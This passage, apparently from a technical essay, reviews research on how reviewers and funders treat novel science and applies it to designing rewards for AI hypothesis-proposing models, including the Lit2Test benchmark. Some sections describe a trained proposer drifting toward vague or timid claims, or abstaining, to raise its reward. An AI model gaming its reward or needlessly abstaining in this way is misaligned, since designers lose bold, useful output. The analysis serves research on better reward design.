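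The journals accepted 32% of the manuscripts in the analysis. They accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional fifth. The most successful manuscripts therefore added a few unusual combinations to a mostly conventional base. *Cell* was an exception and preferred novel, unconventional manuscripts.

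Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. At *Cell*, editors sent the most novel fifth of manuscripts out for review 14.5 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Among manuscripts with equally favourable reviews, they accepted the most novel fifth 18.1 points more often. Reviewers, whose job most resembles a critic's, were roughly neutral. Their recommendations hardly varied with novelty, except in the physical sciences, where the most novel fifth received a positive recommendation 5.8 points more often. They also disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others.

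This study's weak point is its missing manuscripts. Teplitskiy and colleagues needed a published version to calculate novelty, and they could not find one for 46% of the manuscripts that *Cell* had rejected. The gap is wider for the physics publisher, where the analysis included only 6,785 of 44,350 submissions. If rejected novel papers are less likely than rejected ordinary ones to be published elsewhere, leaving them out makes novel papers look more successful than they were. Suppose a journal receives 100 novel and 100 ordinary papers and accepts 10 of each. If 50 of the rejected novel papers and 40 of the rejected ordinary ones are never published, the apparent acceptance rates are 20% and 16.7%, although the true rate is 10% for both.

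A bias of this kind could account for part of the 5.9 points, but it would have to be much stronger to produce the large gaps at *Cell*. In a subset of 2,778 submissions to *Cell* for which Teplitskiy and colleagues had both the original and the published version, novelty at submission still predicted acceptance. This addresses the worry that authors change their references during review, but it still leaves out the papers that were never found.

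### What could reconcile the results

The findings may differ partly because the studies measured novelty differently. In the medical school's competition, a proposal ranked as highly novel if a large share of all its keyword pairs were new. In the journal study, a manuscript could rank as highly novel with only a small share of unusual pairs, because the measure uses only the most unusual tenth. A manuscript in which nearly half the pairs were unusual would also score low on conventionality, and most of the journals accepted such manuscripts less often. In the 2016 analysis, the medical school's evaluators rewarded small amounts of novelty. Grant evaluators and journals may therefore both like a new element in a familiar setting and dislike work that is unfamiliar throughout.

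The journal study estimated the effects of novelty and conventionality together, so its 5.9-point difference is between manuscripts that are equally conventional. Making a paper more novel will often make it less conventional, and the loss from being less conventional could exceed the gain from novelty.

The stage of the research matters too. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom in which unbiased reviewers reject surprising ideas as proposals and welcome them as papers, because only a paper comes with results. A short calculation illustrates the idea. Take a claim that reviewers consider 5% likely, and an experiment that comes out positive 90% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Before the experiment, the applicant can say little to move reviewers from 5%. After a positive result, the probability is

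(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.49.

The same result raises the probability of a safe claim only from 95% to 99.7%. An editor who wants papers that change readers' minds will prefer the bold claim, while a panel that wants projects likely to succeed will prefer the safe one, even if the editor and the panel hold the same beliefs.

Selection could also explain some of the contrast. Journals receive only research that has been carried out, so the weakest novel ideas may never reach an editor. Studies of funded grants have a similar limitation. In *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants*, Zhuang and Acuna (2019) compared the wording of about 170,000 American grants with that of earlier grants and found that papers from the more novel ones received more citations. The estimated difference between a completely incremental and a completely novel grant was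 47 citations per paper for National Science Foundation grants and 17 for National Institutes of Health grants.

This could mean either that panels recognise good novel work or that they demand more of novel proposals than of others. In the second case, the few novel proposals that succeed would be unusually good, so their papers would attract more citations. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to compare novel and conventional proposals that only just won funding, which Zhuang and Acuna could not do because they did not have the review scores.

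Of these explanations, the difference in stage bears most directly on AI critics. A critic that argues from the published literature is like a grant reviewer. It has little evidence to move it from the background forecast, so it will tend to reject a bold hypothesis even when the proposer has a good private reason for it. A critic that runs an experiment is closer to a journal reviewer, because the results can support the hypothesis if it is true.

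## Whether researchers respond by proposing safer work

When reviewers mark down novel proposals, they change which projects get funded, but this doesn't by itself make the next round of proposals safer. Researchers might give up bold ideas that they expect reviewers to reject. Bold researchers might lose their funding and leave, making the field more cautious even though no individual researcher has changed. Or researchers might continue doing bold work but leave it out of their applications, which would then look more timid than the research itself.

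### Paying people to try an unknown method

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models adaptation as a worker's choice between two methods over two periods. The known method succeeds with probability p₁. The unknown method has a lower expected probability of success, E[p₂], but a single success would raise that estimate above p₁. A worker who tries the unknown method first can keep it if it succeeds and return to the known one if it fails. Ignoring the cost of the work, this is worthwhile when

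E[p₂] ≥ p₁ − p₁g/(1 + g),

where g is how far above p₁ the estimate would rise after a success. If the known method works half the time and one success would prove that the unknown one always works, g is 0.5 and the threshold is one-third. The worker can accept worse odds in the first period because the result improves the choice in the second.

An employer who cannot see which method the worker uses has to influence the choice through pay. Paying for an early success would encourage the worker to use the known method, which is more likely to produce one. Manso's best contract for exploration therefore pays nothing for success in the first period and pays for success in the second, even after an early failure, so a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the unknown method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may also pay for early failure,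 because failing is then the best evidence that the worker tried it.

The workers in this model do not mind risk, but they still need the protection because without it the known method can pay them more. The employer also has to commit to the later payment in advance. A series of one-period contracts cannot reproduce the scheme, and in some cases no such series will persuade the worker to explore.

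*Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2011) describes a game based on the model. Over two periods, thirty players chose between prospecting on one of two mountains and staying at home. Mountain 1 yielded 100 gold nuggets half the time. Mountain 2 was either rich, yielding 100 every time, or empty, and it cost slightly more to prospect. If Mountain 2 has a 35% chance of being rich, trying it first yields an average of 102.5 nuggets over the two periods, compared with 100 from Mountain 1. A player who keeps 10% of all the gold gains only 0.25 nuggets by trying Mountain 2 first and pays 0.675 more in costs, so Mountain 1 is the better choice. A player who keeps 10% of only the second period's gold earns about 5.6 nuggets after costs by trying Mountain 2 first and at most 4.75 otherwise.

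Each player tried every pay scheme. In the base case, 24 of the 30 players explored when only the second period paid, 9 when both periods paid, and 3 when they received a fixed wage.

The published version, *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013), concentrates on a less artificial task. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location and the lemonade's price, colour and recipe. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a strategy for the business district and admitted never having tried another location. The most profitable location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe and price.

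| Pay scheme | Participants | Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | Participants at the school in the last period | Average profit per period (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage of 50 francs per period | 51 | 60% | 60% | 102 |
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 46 | 51% | 40% | 96 |
| Half the profits from the last 10 periods | 47 | 82% | 80% | 111 |

Participants who received half of all profits faced no penalty for a bad period. They only earned less than they would have with the manager's strategy, but that was enough to keep many of them in the business district. A proposer can likewise prefer safe claims when λ is zero. Under the fixed wage, failure didn't reduce pay, but participants also lost the reason to search carefully, and they spent less time on each decision and kept fewer records. The difference between the fixed-wage and profit-sharing groups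 at the school (60% and 40%) may be due to chance (p = 0.09), so the evidence that ordinary profit-sharing does worse than a fixed wage is weaker than the evidence that late rewards help.

Ederer and Manso then added a threat of dismissal to the late-reward scheme. The game ended after ten periods for anyone who had made less than 800 francs, a target that participants could reach without exploring. In those ten periods, participants chose locations outside the business district 47% of the time, compared with 82% without the threat. The figure was 59% when dismissed participants received 250 francs in compensation.

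A pay scheme can also act as a hint, since people whose early profits do not count may guess that there is something to find. To check this, the researchers showed 70 new participants both profit-based schemes and had each roll a die to decide which one they got. Of those who got the late-reward scheme, 69% still ended up at the school. The experiment measures how pay affects people's willingness to explore. It doesn't show how often exploring is worthwhile in science, because the researchers designed the game so that exploring was worthwhile.

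### Scientists with more forgiving funders

For working scientists, the closest comparison is between two American funders. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares 73 biomedical scientists, appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute between 1993 and 1995, with 393 winners of early-career prizes who still needed grants from funders such as the NIH. The institute, a private organisation, usually funds people for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and keeps funding them for two years if it ends their appointment. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years and supports a specified project, and the NIH is less forgiving of failure when it decides on renewal.

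The institute seemed to tolerate early failure. A scientist's achievements did not significantly predict whether the institute renewed their first appointment, but did predict whether it renewed their second.

Azoulay and colleagues compared how the output of Hughes scientists and prize winners changed, giving more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Hughes scientists before the appointment. They estimate that a Hughes appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39% and nearly doubled the number of their papers in the most-cited 1%. The groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after the appointment. Hughes scientists also used newer keywords and moved further from their earlier topics.

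The researchers also found 35% more "flops", papers that ranked lower in citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. They take this as a sign of riskier research. But total output rose by about as much, so a given paper by a Hughes scientist was probably no more likely to flop. The change in topics is better evidence of exploration, because a scientist could publish more papers without changing topic.

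These scientists were not assigned to their funders at random, so the institute's judges may have picked people who were about to branch out anyway. Adjusting for past publications cannot rule that out. Hughes scientists also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH funding. Their prestige may have attracted better students. The comparison suggests that some part of the Hughes package encourages bold work, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from tolerating failure.

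Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, studied two parts of such a package separately, the size and the length of a grant. They asked professors at American research universities how a hypothetical grant of random size and length would change their research. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15–30% changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do.

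This survey is the best evidence against strong adaptation, although it covers only money and time. Professors did not have to compete for the imaginary grant, so the survey could not measure how they respond when they expect reviewers to score novel proposals lower. Tenured professors responded more to longer grants than untenured ones did, which is consistent with the lemonade experiment, where the threat of dismissal undid much of the benefit of late rewards.

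### Why scientists might choose rewards that favour caution

Gross and Bergstrom explain why scientists might not reward more risk-taking, even though they largely decide among themselves what earns prestige and jobs. In their model, the scientific community sees a researcher's results but not the effort or risk behind them, so it can't tell whether a project produced nothing publishable because it was an unlucky gamble or because the researcher was lazy. If failures earned as much as successes, nobody would have a reason to work, so the community has to reward publishable results more. This also makes safe projects more attractive. Very large rewards for major discoveries could offset this effect, but they would leave many researchers with little reward for their work. Researchers dislike that uncertainty, so they settle for more equal rewards and slower progress.

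In a numerical example, a researcher chooses effort e and risk r, each between 0 and 1. The project gives a publishable result with probability e(1 − r), and such a result is worth r on average, so

average scientific value = e × r(1 − r).

The maximum is 0.25, with full effort and r = 1/2. The rewards that researchers would choose for themselves produce about 0.203, or 19% less.

This loss depends on two assumptions: that effort is hidden and that researchers dislike an uncertain income. If the community could observe effort, it could pay the same wage to everyone who worked hard, and researchers would have no reason to avoid risk, even if risk remained hidden. In this example, if researchers cared only about their average income, the community could pay each of them exactly what their result was worth, and they would choose full effort and r = 1/2.

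The model also gives each researcher a single project. A researcher with several could combine risky and safe ones, which would reduce the danger of having nothing to show.

### When cautious laboratories multiply

A field can become more cautious even if none of its members do. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) simulates 100 laboratories that never change their approach. A conservative laboratory succeeds 80% of the time and earns one unit of credit per success. A risky one succeeds much less often, at a randomly set rate, but earns more credit when it does. In each round, the oldest laboratory in a random sample closes, and the one with the most credit in another sample founds a new laboratory of the same type, much as a successful professor's students might start laboratories like the professor's.

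Risky laboratories could do well even when they earned less on average. In one set of simulations, a risky success was worth 10 units, and the average risky laboratory earned about 0.5 units per round, compared with 0.8 for a conservative one. The two types still won equally often, because only the top earner in each sample founded a new laboratory, and the best risky laboratories succeeded up to 18% of the time, earning up to 1.8 units per round. Stronger competition, represented by larger samples, helped the risky laboratories further. This contradicts the common view that fierce competition for jobs must make science more conservative, although competition may still make individual scientists more careful.

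In the simulations with a 10-unit reward for a risky success, students of risky laboratories drew a new success rate at random instead of inheriting their adviser's, but the large reward made up for this. A 7-unit reward was too small to do so. The best risky laboratory then earned about 1.3 units per round, but a student who had to find a new risky idea could expect only about 0.36, less than half of what a conservative student earned. Risky laboratories won more often when students were more likely to inherit their adviser's success rate. When inheritance was unlikely, conservative laboratories usually took over, because their methods kept working for the next generation.

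O'Connor presents this as a way science could become conservative, and does not estimate how often students inherit success in practice. Reviewers who penalise novelty would strengthen the effect by making risky projects fail more often. In the Swiss programme that Ayoubi and colleagues studied, applications led by novel scientists won funding less often, but the study did not establish whether unsuccessful applicants left science or changed their research.

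Temperament may also affect how much risk researchers take in their work. *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023) reports that professors who take more risks in their personal lives also tend to describe their research as riskier. If risk-taking is partly a stable trait, the riskiness of research could depend as much on who enters and stays in science as on how scientists respond to incentives. The survey covered only professors, so it cannot show whether the profession screens out people who take more risks.

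### Bold work that reviewers never see

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. As Azoulay and colleagues recount, the reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work and told him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He took the money and put almost all his effort into the third, which later earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. A more guarded applicant would have left it out and done it anyway. Azoulay and colleagues add that many researchers apply to the NIH with work that is already well advanced. Someone who read only their applications would think these researchers more cautious than they are.

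Publications can mislead in the same way, because failed projects often leave no paper. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, analysed chemicals that appeared together in about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of these links repeated a known pair, 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. Suppose scientists looked for new links in 30% of the projects they began, and that 35% of those projects led to a paper, compared with 90% of the rest. New links would then make up about 14% of the published work, which is close to the real figure but only about half their share of the projects begun.

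The proportions hardly changed over those 25 years, while the number of unexplored pairs grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones. Foster and colleagues infer that scientists increasingly preferred familiar links. But their model measures this preference relative to the number of available pairs, so the measured preference would rise even if scientists kept devoting the same share of their work to new links. Most of the extra pairs may not have been worth studying.

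Papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for those with a new link and 12.90 for those with a new chemical. A scientist who wants to maximise citations should therefore pursue a new link only if the project's chance of publication is at least 76% of a repeat project's (8.38/11.00). For a new chemical, the figure is 65%. Foster and colleagues doubt that risky projects succeed so often, although they could not observe the failures. If they are right, citations alone would favour safe work, and scientists take more risks than citations justify. They probably do so in the hope of exceptional recognition, since prize winners' papers contained new links and new chemicals more often than other papers did.

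### When reviewers adapt as well

Reviewers may also change in response to what authors submit. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, model this for a time when AI has made papers cheap to produce. Authors either explore or write papers designed for acceptance, and reviewers either check the claims carefully or rely on superficial signs of quality. In their example, acceptance is worth 1, exploring costs 0.2, and writing for acceptance costs 0.1. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of the others, and superficial reviewers do the opposite. If y is the share of superficial reviews, then

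advantage of writing for acceptance = 0.4y − 0.1.

Authors therefore gain by abandoning exploration and writing for acceptance once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. The papers they then write add to reviewers' workload, and reviewers gain by reviewing superficially once more than half the authors write for acceptance. Depending on where it starts, the community ends up either with exploration and careful review or with neither. The acceptance rate is 65% in both cases, but the scientific value per submission is 0.65 in the first and 0.39 in the second.

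The lower value follows from the assumption that a paper written for acceptance is worth 60% as much as an exploratory one. Liu and colleagues point out that if it were worth 120% as much, the value would rise to 0.78. Getting out is difficult regardless of this assumption. Once superficial review is universal, an author who goes back to exploring loses 0.3 and a reviewer who goes back to careful checking loses 0.2, so neither has a reason to change first. The numbers are illustrative, and the model does not distinguish between people changing their behavior and people being replaced by others.

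### How far a trained proposer resembles a researcher

Reinforcement learning is more like O'Connor's selection among laboratories than like a scientist planning a career. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, much as the simulation multiplies successful laboratories. In the model by Liu and colleagues, a practice with share x spreads at a rate proportional to x(1 − x) times its advantage, and the corresponding factor in a proposer's training was σ(1 − σ). In both cases, a practice that has almost disappeared recovers very slowly, even once it is the better choice.

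But O'Connor's simulation copies the best laboratory in a sample, which favours laboratories with variable results, whereas GRPO compares each output with its group's average. The effect of inheritance may carry over better to GRPO. Rewarding a bold claim that survives on evidence specific to one question may teach the proposer little about the next question, while a habit of making safe claims works on almost any question.

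Gross and Bergstrom's explanation fits a proposer less well. A proposer has no income to protect, and standard training does not make it averse to risk. The designer can record how much computation it used and can usually read its reasoning, though judging whether that reasoning was careful is harder. In Manso's model, the conflict between employer and worker disappears if neither method of working is a burden to the worker, and a proposer bears no such burden. If a proposer becomes timid, the reward and the training method are likelier causes, and the designer can change both without having to persuade a whole profession.

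Failures also matter less to a proposer than to a scientist. A scientist completes a limited number of projects in a career, and colleagues remember the failures. A proposer can generate thousands of hypotheses in one training run and has no reputation to lose. This advantage shrinks if each test requires an expensive experiment, because the laboratory can then afford few failures.

On the other hand, people have reasons to explore that a proposer may lack. Participants on a fixed wage still tried new locations, and Capecchi risked his grant on a project that his reviewers had told him to drop. Curiosity and prizes don't matter to the training of a proposer whose reward depends only on whether its claims survive. People can also respond to a new pay scheme as soon as someone explains it, as participants in the lemonade experiment did. A proposer in training learns only from claims it has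 made, so a higher reward for bold claims has no effect until it happens to make one.

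## Telling timid hypotheses from vague ones

A proposer that keeps losing reward on bold claims can switch to safe ones or vague ones. Either change raises the survival rate of its hypotheses, so a designer cannot tell from the survival rate alone which has happened. The difference matters because the usual remedy for vagueness, requiring the proposer to state an observation that would refute each hypothesis, does not prevent timidity.

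### One hypothesis written three ways

Suppose a laboratory can test ten substances at a time on leukaemia cells to see which kills the most cells. In the bold version, a proposer considers ten compounds that nobody has studied and predicts that compound 7 will come first because it blocks an enzyme these cells need. The background forecast gives each compound a 10% chance of coming first. The proposer's reasoning, if it is sound, raises compound 7's chance to 80%.

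The proposer could make the claim timid by changing the substances to cytarabine, which doctors have used against leukaemia for decades, and nine sugars, and predicting that cytarabine will kill the most cells. A haematologist might give this a probability of 95%, allowing for mislabelled tubes and other accidents, and someone who accepted the proposer's claim might say 97%.

The proposer could make the claim vague by keeping compound 7 but changing the wording to "compound 7 may influence the survival of leukaemia cells, depending on dose and context". Any of the ten compounds could then come first without contradicting the claim.

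The bold version survives its test 80% of the time if the proposer's reasoning is sound and 10% of the time if that reasoning is worthless. The timid version survives at least 95% of the time because everyone already knows the likely result, and the vague version always survives because no result counts against it.

### Entropy and divergence

Two measurements separate these cases, both using the probabilities of the ten possible results. Let q be a result's probability in the background forecast, and p the probability someone would give that result after accepting the claim.

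Entropy measures how spread out the claim's forecast is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

The sum runs over all ten results and is measured in bits. Entropy is zero if the claim makes one result certain, and reaches its maximum of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, if all ten are equally likely.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy, measures how far the claim's forecast departs from the background forecast:

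D = Σ p log₂(p/q).

It is zero when the two forecasts are identical, and it has no upper limit. Climate scientists use it for much the same purpose. *Quantifying the Predictability of ENSO Complexity* (2022) uses it to measure how much an El Niño forecast adds to what the long-run climate record already implies.

For the timid claim, with the leftover probability spread evenly over the nine sugars, the calculation is

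entropy = −0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 0.03 log₂(0.03/9) = 0.043 + 0.247 = 0.29

divergence = 0.97 log₂(0.97/0.95) + 0.03 log₂(0.03/0.05) = 0.029 − 0.022 = 0.007.

The table gives the results for all three versions, and for a claim that contradicts the accepted view.

| Claim | Background forecast | Claim's forecast | Entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid: cytarabine beats nine sugars | 0.95 for cytarabine | 0.97 for cytarabine | 0.29 | 0.007 |
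| Vague: compound 7 may influence survival | 0.10 for each | 0.10 for each | 3.32 | 0 |
| Bold: compound 7 beats nine other new compounds | 0.10 for each | 0.80 for compound 7 | 1.36 | 1.97 |
| Bold and contrary: a named sugar beats cytarabine | 0.95 for cytarabine | 0.80 for the sugar | 1.36 | 5.97 |

The vague claim is the one with high entropy, and the timid claim is the one with low entropy and almost no divergence. The timid claim has the lowest entropy in the table, so rewarding precision alone would favor it over both bold claims.

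Divergence is also the average evidence, in bits, that one test provides for the claim over the background forecast if the claim's forecast is right. Evidence of 20 to 1 is 4.32 bits. The laboratory would need two or three independent tests to collect that much for the bold claim about compound 7 and about 610 for the timid claim, and no number of tests would be enough for the vague one.

Divergence needs to be measured from existing knowledge here, because divergence from a flat forecast equals 3.32 bits minus the entropy and so adds no information beyond the entropy. Measured from a flat forecast, the timid claim would score 3.03 bits and the bold one 1.97. A flat reference is sensible in some fields. *Analysis of rainfall seasonality from observations and climate models* (2014), for example, uses one.

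### Why precision is not enough

Psychologists met a similar problem when judging theories by how well they fit data. Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argued that a good fit means little unless the reader also knows what results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether any of them were likely. Unlike a vague claim, which could have fitted anything, a timid claim excludes many results, but only ones that nobody expected.

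*A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) uses two imagined treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder to show how much less a vague hypothesis rules out than a specific one. The vague hypothesis puts treatment A's success rate below 50% and treatment B's above 50%, while the specific one puts them at 20–30% and 70–80%. If every pair of rates is equally likely beforehand, the vague hypothesis covers 25% of the possibilities and the specific one 1%.

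Suppose 5 of 20 patients recover with A and 15 of 20 with B, which fits both hypotheses. Compared with a model that allows any rates, the data favour the specific hypothesis by a factor of 16.5 and the vague one by 3.9. The vague hypothesis can never do much better, because a hypothesis's factor cannot exceed one divided by the share of possible rates it covers. That limit is 4 for the vague hypothesis and 100 for the specific one. However, if the results fall outside the specific hypothesis's narrow range, its factor drops quickly towards zero. A proposer who is penalised for refuted hypotheses has good reason to avoid that risk.

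This example starts from a flat background, so the more precise hypothesis is also the bolder one. To separate the two properties, a designer needs the condition in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* (Vanpaemel, 2020) that a theory passes a strong test only if it might plausibly have failed. The cytarabine claim rules out nine of the ten results, but those nine had only a 5% combined chance of happening. Van Dongen and colleagues object that Vanpaemel does not specify how many plausible results a theory must exclude. Divergence at least expresses boldness as a number, but the designer still has to decide how many bits make a claim bold.

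### Where the forecasts come from

A hypothesis is usually a sentence, and somebody has to turn it into probabilities. This is harder for vague claims than it looks from the table. Suppose the claim is that cytarabine "may affect" leukaemia cells when tested beside nine sugars. A reader who accepts this will still expect cytarabine to beat the sugars, because they already know about the drug. Their forecast is then the background forecast, with an entropy of 0.44 bits and a divergence of zero, so this vague claim looks almost the same as the timid one.

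One way round this is to hide the substances' names when measuring entropy. A reader told only that "substance C may affect the cells" has no reason to favour any result and gives a flat forecast, while a reader told that "substance C will kill more cells than the other nine" gives a sharp forecast. The divergence still has to be calculated from the forecast of a reader who knows the names, because a flat forecast differs from the confident background by 3.43 bits. Using the forecast made without names for both measurements would therefore make an empty claim look bold.

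The background forecast is also uncertain. Language models could supply it cheaply, but when Bao and colleagues asked three of them to rate hypotheses that scientists had also rated, no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality. Agreement was highest on how likely a hypothesis was to be true, which is encouraging because a background forecast requires nearly the same judgment. That correlation is still too weak to settle whether a single claim is timid, so a designer would do better to average over many claims.

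### Claims that are hard to classify

A proposer can keep a bold prediction but shrink its scope. For example, it might predict only that compound 7 will come first in cells from one patient, at one dose. The entropy and divergence for that test stay at 1.36 and 1.97 bits, although the claim now commits the proposer to much less. Popper counted both precision and breadth towards a theory's content, as van Dongen and colleagues point out. To include breadth, a designer can add up the divergence over all the cases of interest. If the laboratory has cells from 100 patients and the results are independent under both forecasts, the general claim has a total divergence of 197 bits and the narrowed one still has 1.97. The narrowed claim is small rather than timid or vague, and that may be appropriate if the proposer's reasoning depends on a mutation only this patient has.

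Other claims are precise but impossible to test. Suppose a proposer predicts that protons decay with an average lifetime of 10⁴⁰ years. This is precise because it excludes every other lifetime. But detectors built to find such decays monitor fewer than 10³⁵ protons, so on average they would have to run for more than 100,000 years to detect one. The proposer would therefore expect them to detect no decays over the next decade, as physicists already do after decades of unsuccessful searches.

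This claim could have a large divergence when calculated over possible lifetimes, but it has almost none when calculated over results the detectors could actually return. The second calculation is the better guide to rewards, because the proposer runs no risk of refutation. A designer should still record separately that the test is infeasible, since a better detector might one day make the claim risky. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system that proposes hypotheses about how AI models work. Its evaluator similarly scores novelty separately from testability, which requires both a specific prediction and a feasible experiment.

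A hedge is less of a problem if it comes with a number. "There is a 30% chance that compound 7 will kill the most cells" triples the background probability and has a divergence of 0.22 bits, although it sounds evasive and its entropy of 3.10 bits is close to the maximum. One failure would not refute it, so a critic that returns only "refuted" or "survived" cannot judge it fairly. A scoring rule can judge such claims fairly if there are enough of them.

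Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts using information theory*, describe a suitable score called ignorance, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. They show that it is equivalent to the expected return from placing bets in proportion to the forecast. Someone who bet this way on the 30% claim, at the 10-to-1 payout that a flat background implies, would triple their money if compound 7 won and keep 78% of it otherwise. If the forecast were right, about 20 such bets would supply 4.32 bits of evidence for it. Nobody could bet this way on a claim that compound 7 "may" win, because it gives no probabilities.

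The same score also reveals unfounded boldness. Divergence measures how much a proposer has risked, but not whether it had a good reason. A proposer could pick a compound at random and give it a 99% chance, for a divergence of 3.21 bits. If the flat background is right, that proposer will score an average of 5.5 bits per claim worse than the background forecast.

A null hypothesis that fixes an effect at exactly zero is as falsifiable as a hypothesis can be, as van Dongen and colleagues note, even though null hypotheses can easily look timid. The hypothesis that a particular sugar has no effect on leukaemia cells is timid. But the hypothesis that a common knee operation relieves arthritis pain no better than a sham operation was bold in 2002, when a trial supported it, because surgeons were performing the operation hundreds of thousands of times a year. If the background gives a null result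 a 5% chance and the claim gives it 80%, and each spreads the rest evenly over nine possible effects, the divergence is 2.75 bits.

A weak test can make even a bold null hypothesis safe, because small studies often miss real effects. Suppose the background forecast gives the operation a 95% chance of working, and a study has a 5% chance of reporting an effect that does not exist. The null hypothesis's forecast of the study's result diverges from the background forecast by 2.40 bits if the study would detect a real effect 90% of the time, but by only 0.27 bits if it would detect one 30% of the time. A designer should therefore calculate divergence from the possible results of the planned study, not from the size of the real effect.

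### What a stated refutation does and does not cure

Requiring a proposer to name an observation that would refute its hypothesis works well against vagueness. The proposer of "compound 7 may influence survival" cannot name one without turning the sentence into a real prediction. But the requirement does not deter timid hypotheses. The proposer of the cytarabine claim can satisfy it by naming an observation that will almost certainly never happen, such as a sugar killing more cells than cytarabine.

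The requirement can even make timid hypotheses more common. In the earlier example, the reward was 1 for a safe claim and 8 for a bold one. Suppose the proposer can also make a vague claim, which always survives and has a reward of 1. With a refutation penalty of λ = 1, the average reward is 1 for the vague claim, 0.815 for the safe claim, 0.665 for the bold claim and 0 for abstaining. A proposer that maximises its reward will make the vague claim. If the designer then rejects every hypothesis that doesn't specify an observation that would refute it, the proposer will switch to the safe claim, and its hypotheses will become more testable but no bolder.

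The effect of banning vague hypotheses depends on λ. Between 0.59 and 0.79, the bold claim is the proposer's second-best option, so the ban produces bold hypotheses. Between 0.79 and 9.8 it produces safe ones, and above 9.8 the proposer does best to abstain. Abstention is the easiest of these responses to notice because the designer can count the missing hypotheses, but training can push a model to abstain even when the payoffs don't justify it.

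Stating what observation would refute a claim also tells the critic what to look for, so the critic will probably catch more false claims. That is normally an improvement, but in the earlier example, raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% was enough to make the safe claim the better choice even with no penalty.

### The Lit2Test benchmark

*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Lit2Test, a benchmark built around this requirement and released in August 2026. Lit2Test gives a model four related machine-learning papers that leave some disagreement or open question between them. The model must return a proposal with six fields: a gap in the literature, a hypothesis, the smallest experiment that could test it, one decisive measurement, a result that would support the hypothesis and a result that would refute it. Wang and colleagues call this proposal a contract because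 the model commits to it before anyone runs the experiment.

They collected proposals from four models on 200 groups of papers and had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the proposals in pairs. It compared each of the 1,200 pairs in both orders and chose the same winner both times in 950. GPT-5.2 ranked first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

The refuting result hardly affected these rankings. When the judge scored the fields separately in 180 comparisons, it saw a difference in falsifiability in only 33, and falsifiability alone decided only one. The judge did take the field into account, since the intact proposal won all 40 comparisons in which the researchers had deliberately spoiled the refuting result. Evidently all the models could name a refuting result when asked, and Wang and colleagues conclude that falsifiability acts as a minimum standard for admission. Most of the differences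 came from how small and feasible the experiment was and how well the measurement matched the hypothesis.

A timid proposal can meet that standard. The cytarabine claim could easily fill most of the contract, with a plate of cells as its experiment and the share of dead cells as its measurement. The judge's instructions favour specific hypotheses and minimal, feasible tests, and do not mention novelty or surprise. They do favour proposals that use a tension between the papers, which gives some protection against timidity because the answer is less predictable where researchers disagree. That protection comes from the choice of papers, not from the refuting result.

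Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the contract may seem to limit creativity, but reply that their controls show no loss of quality. Those controls compared the same content in two formats, and compared the models' proposals with crude ones built from keywords and templates. In a further check, the judge did not systematically prefer a proposal with the refuting result filled in to an otherwise identical one without it. None of these tests measures whether models choose safer hypotheses when they must state how they could be wrong. Researchers could test this by having the same models write proposals with and without the requirement, then comparing the background forecasts of the two sets.

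A prompt can include separate requirements for boldness and precision. The prompt in *Before the Action* (2026), another benchmark, requires a hypothesis to be "non-trivial" and "specific". However, it also forbids speculation beyond the material provided, which discourages some of the boldest hypotheses.

### Rewarding ideas that match published papers

*Debate as Reward* illustrates how the same reward can produce both vagueness and a preference for expected ideas. In the study, a model received a research question from a published paper and proposed a method for answering it. A panel of judge agents compared the proposal with the paper's abstract, which the model could not see, and gave a reward of 1 if the core method matched and 0 otherwise.

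The vague and generic ideas that appeared during development probably earned rewards because a loosely worded method can seem to match many abstracts. The researchers responded by making the judges stricter. On 177 examples labelled by experts, an early single judge was wrong about 15% of the matches it accepted. The final panel accepted no false matches, but it missed 70% of the true ones.

A stricter judge removes the reward for vagueness, but a sound idea that differs from the published one still earns nothing. An idea that many researchers would think of is more likely to match, so the reward probably favours ideas with a high background forecast. The researchers acknowledge that it might favour proposals resembling well-known work. The bias is weaker than it would be with older papers, because the researchers chose papers published after the model's training data ended, so the model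 could not score well by remembering them.

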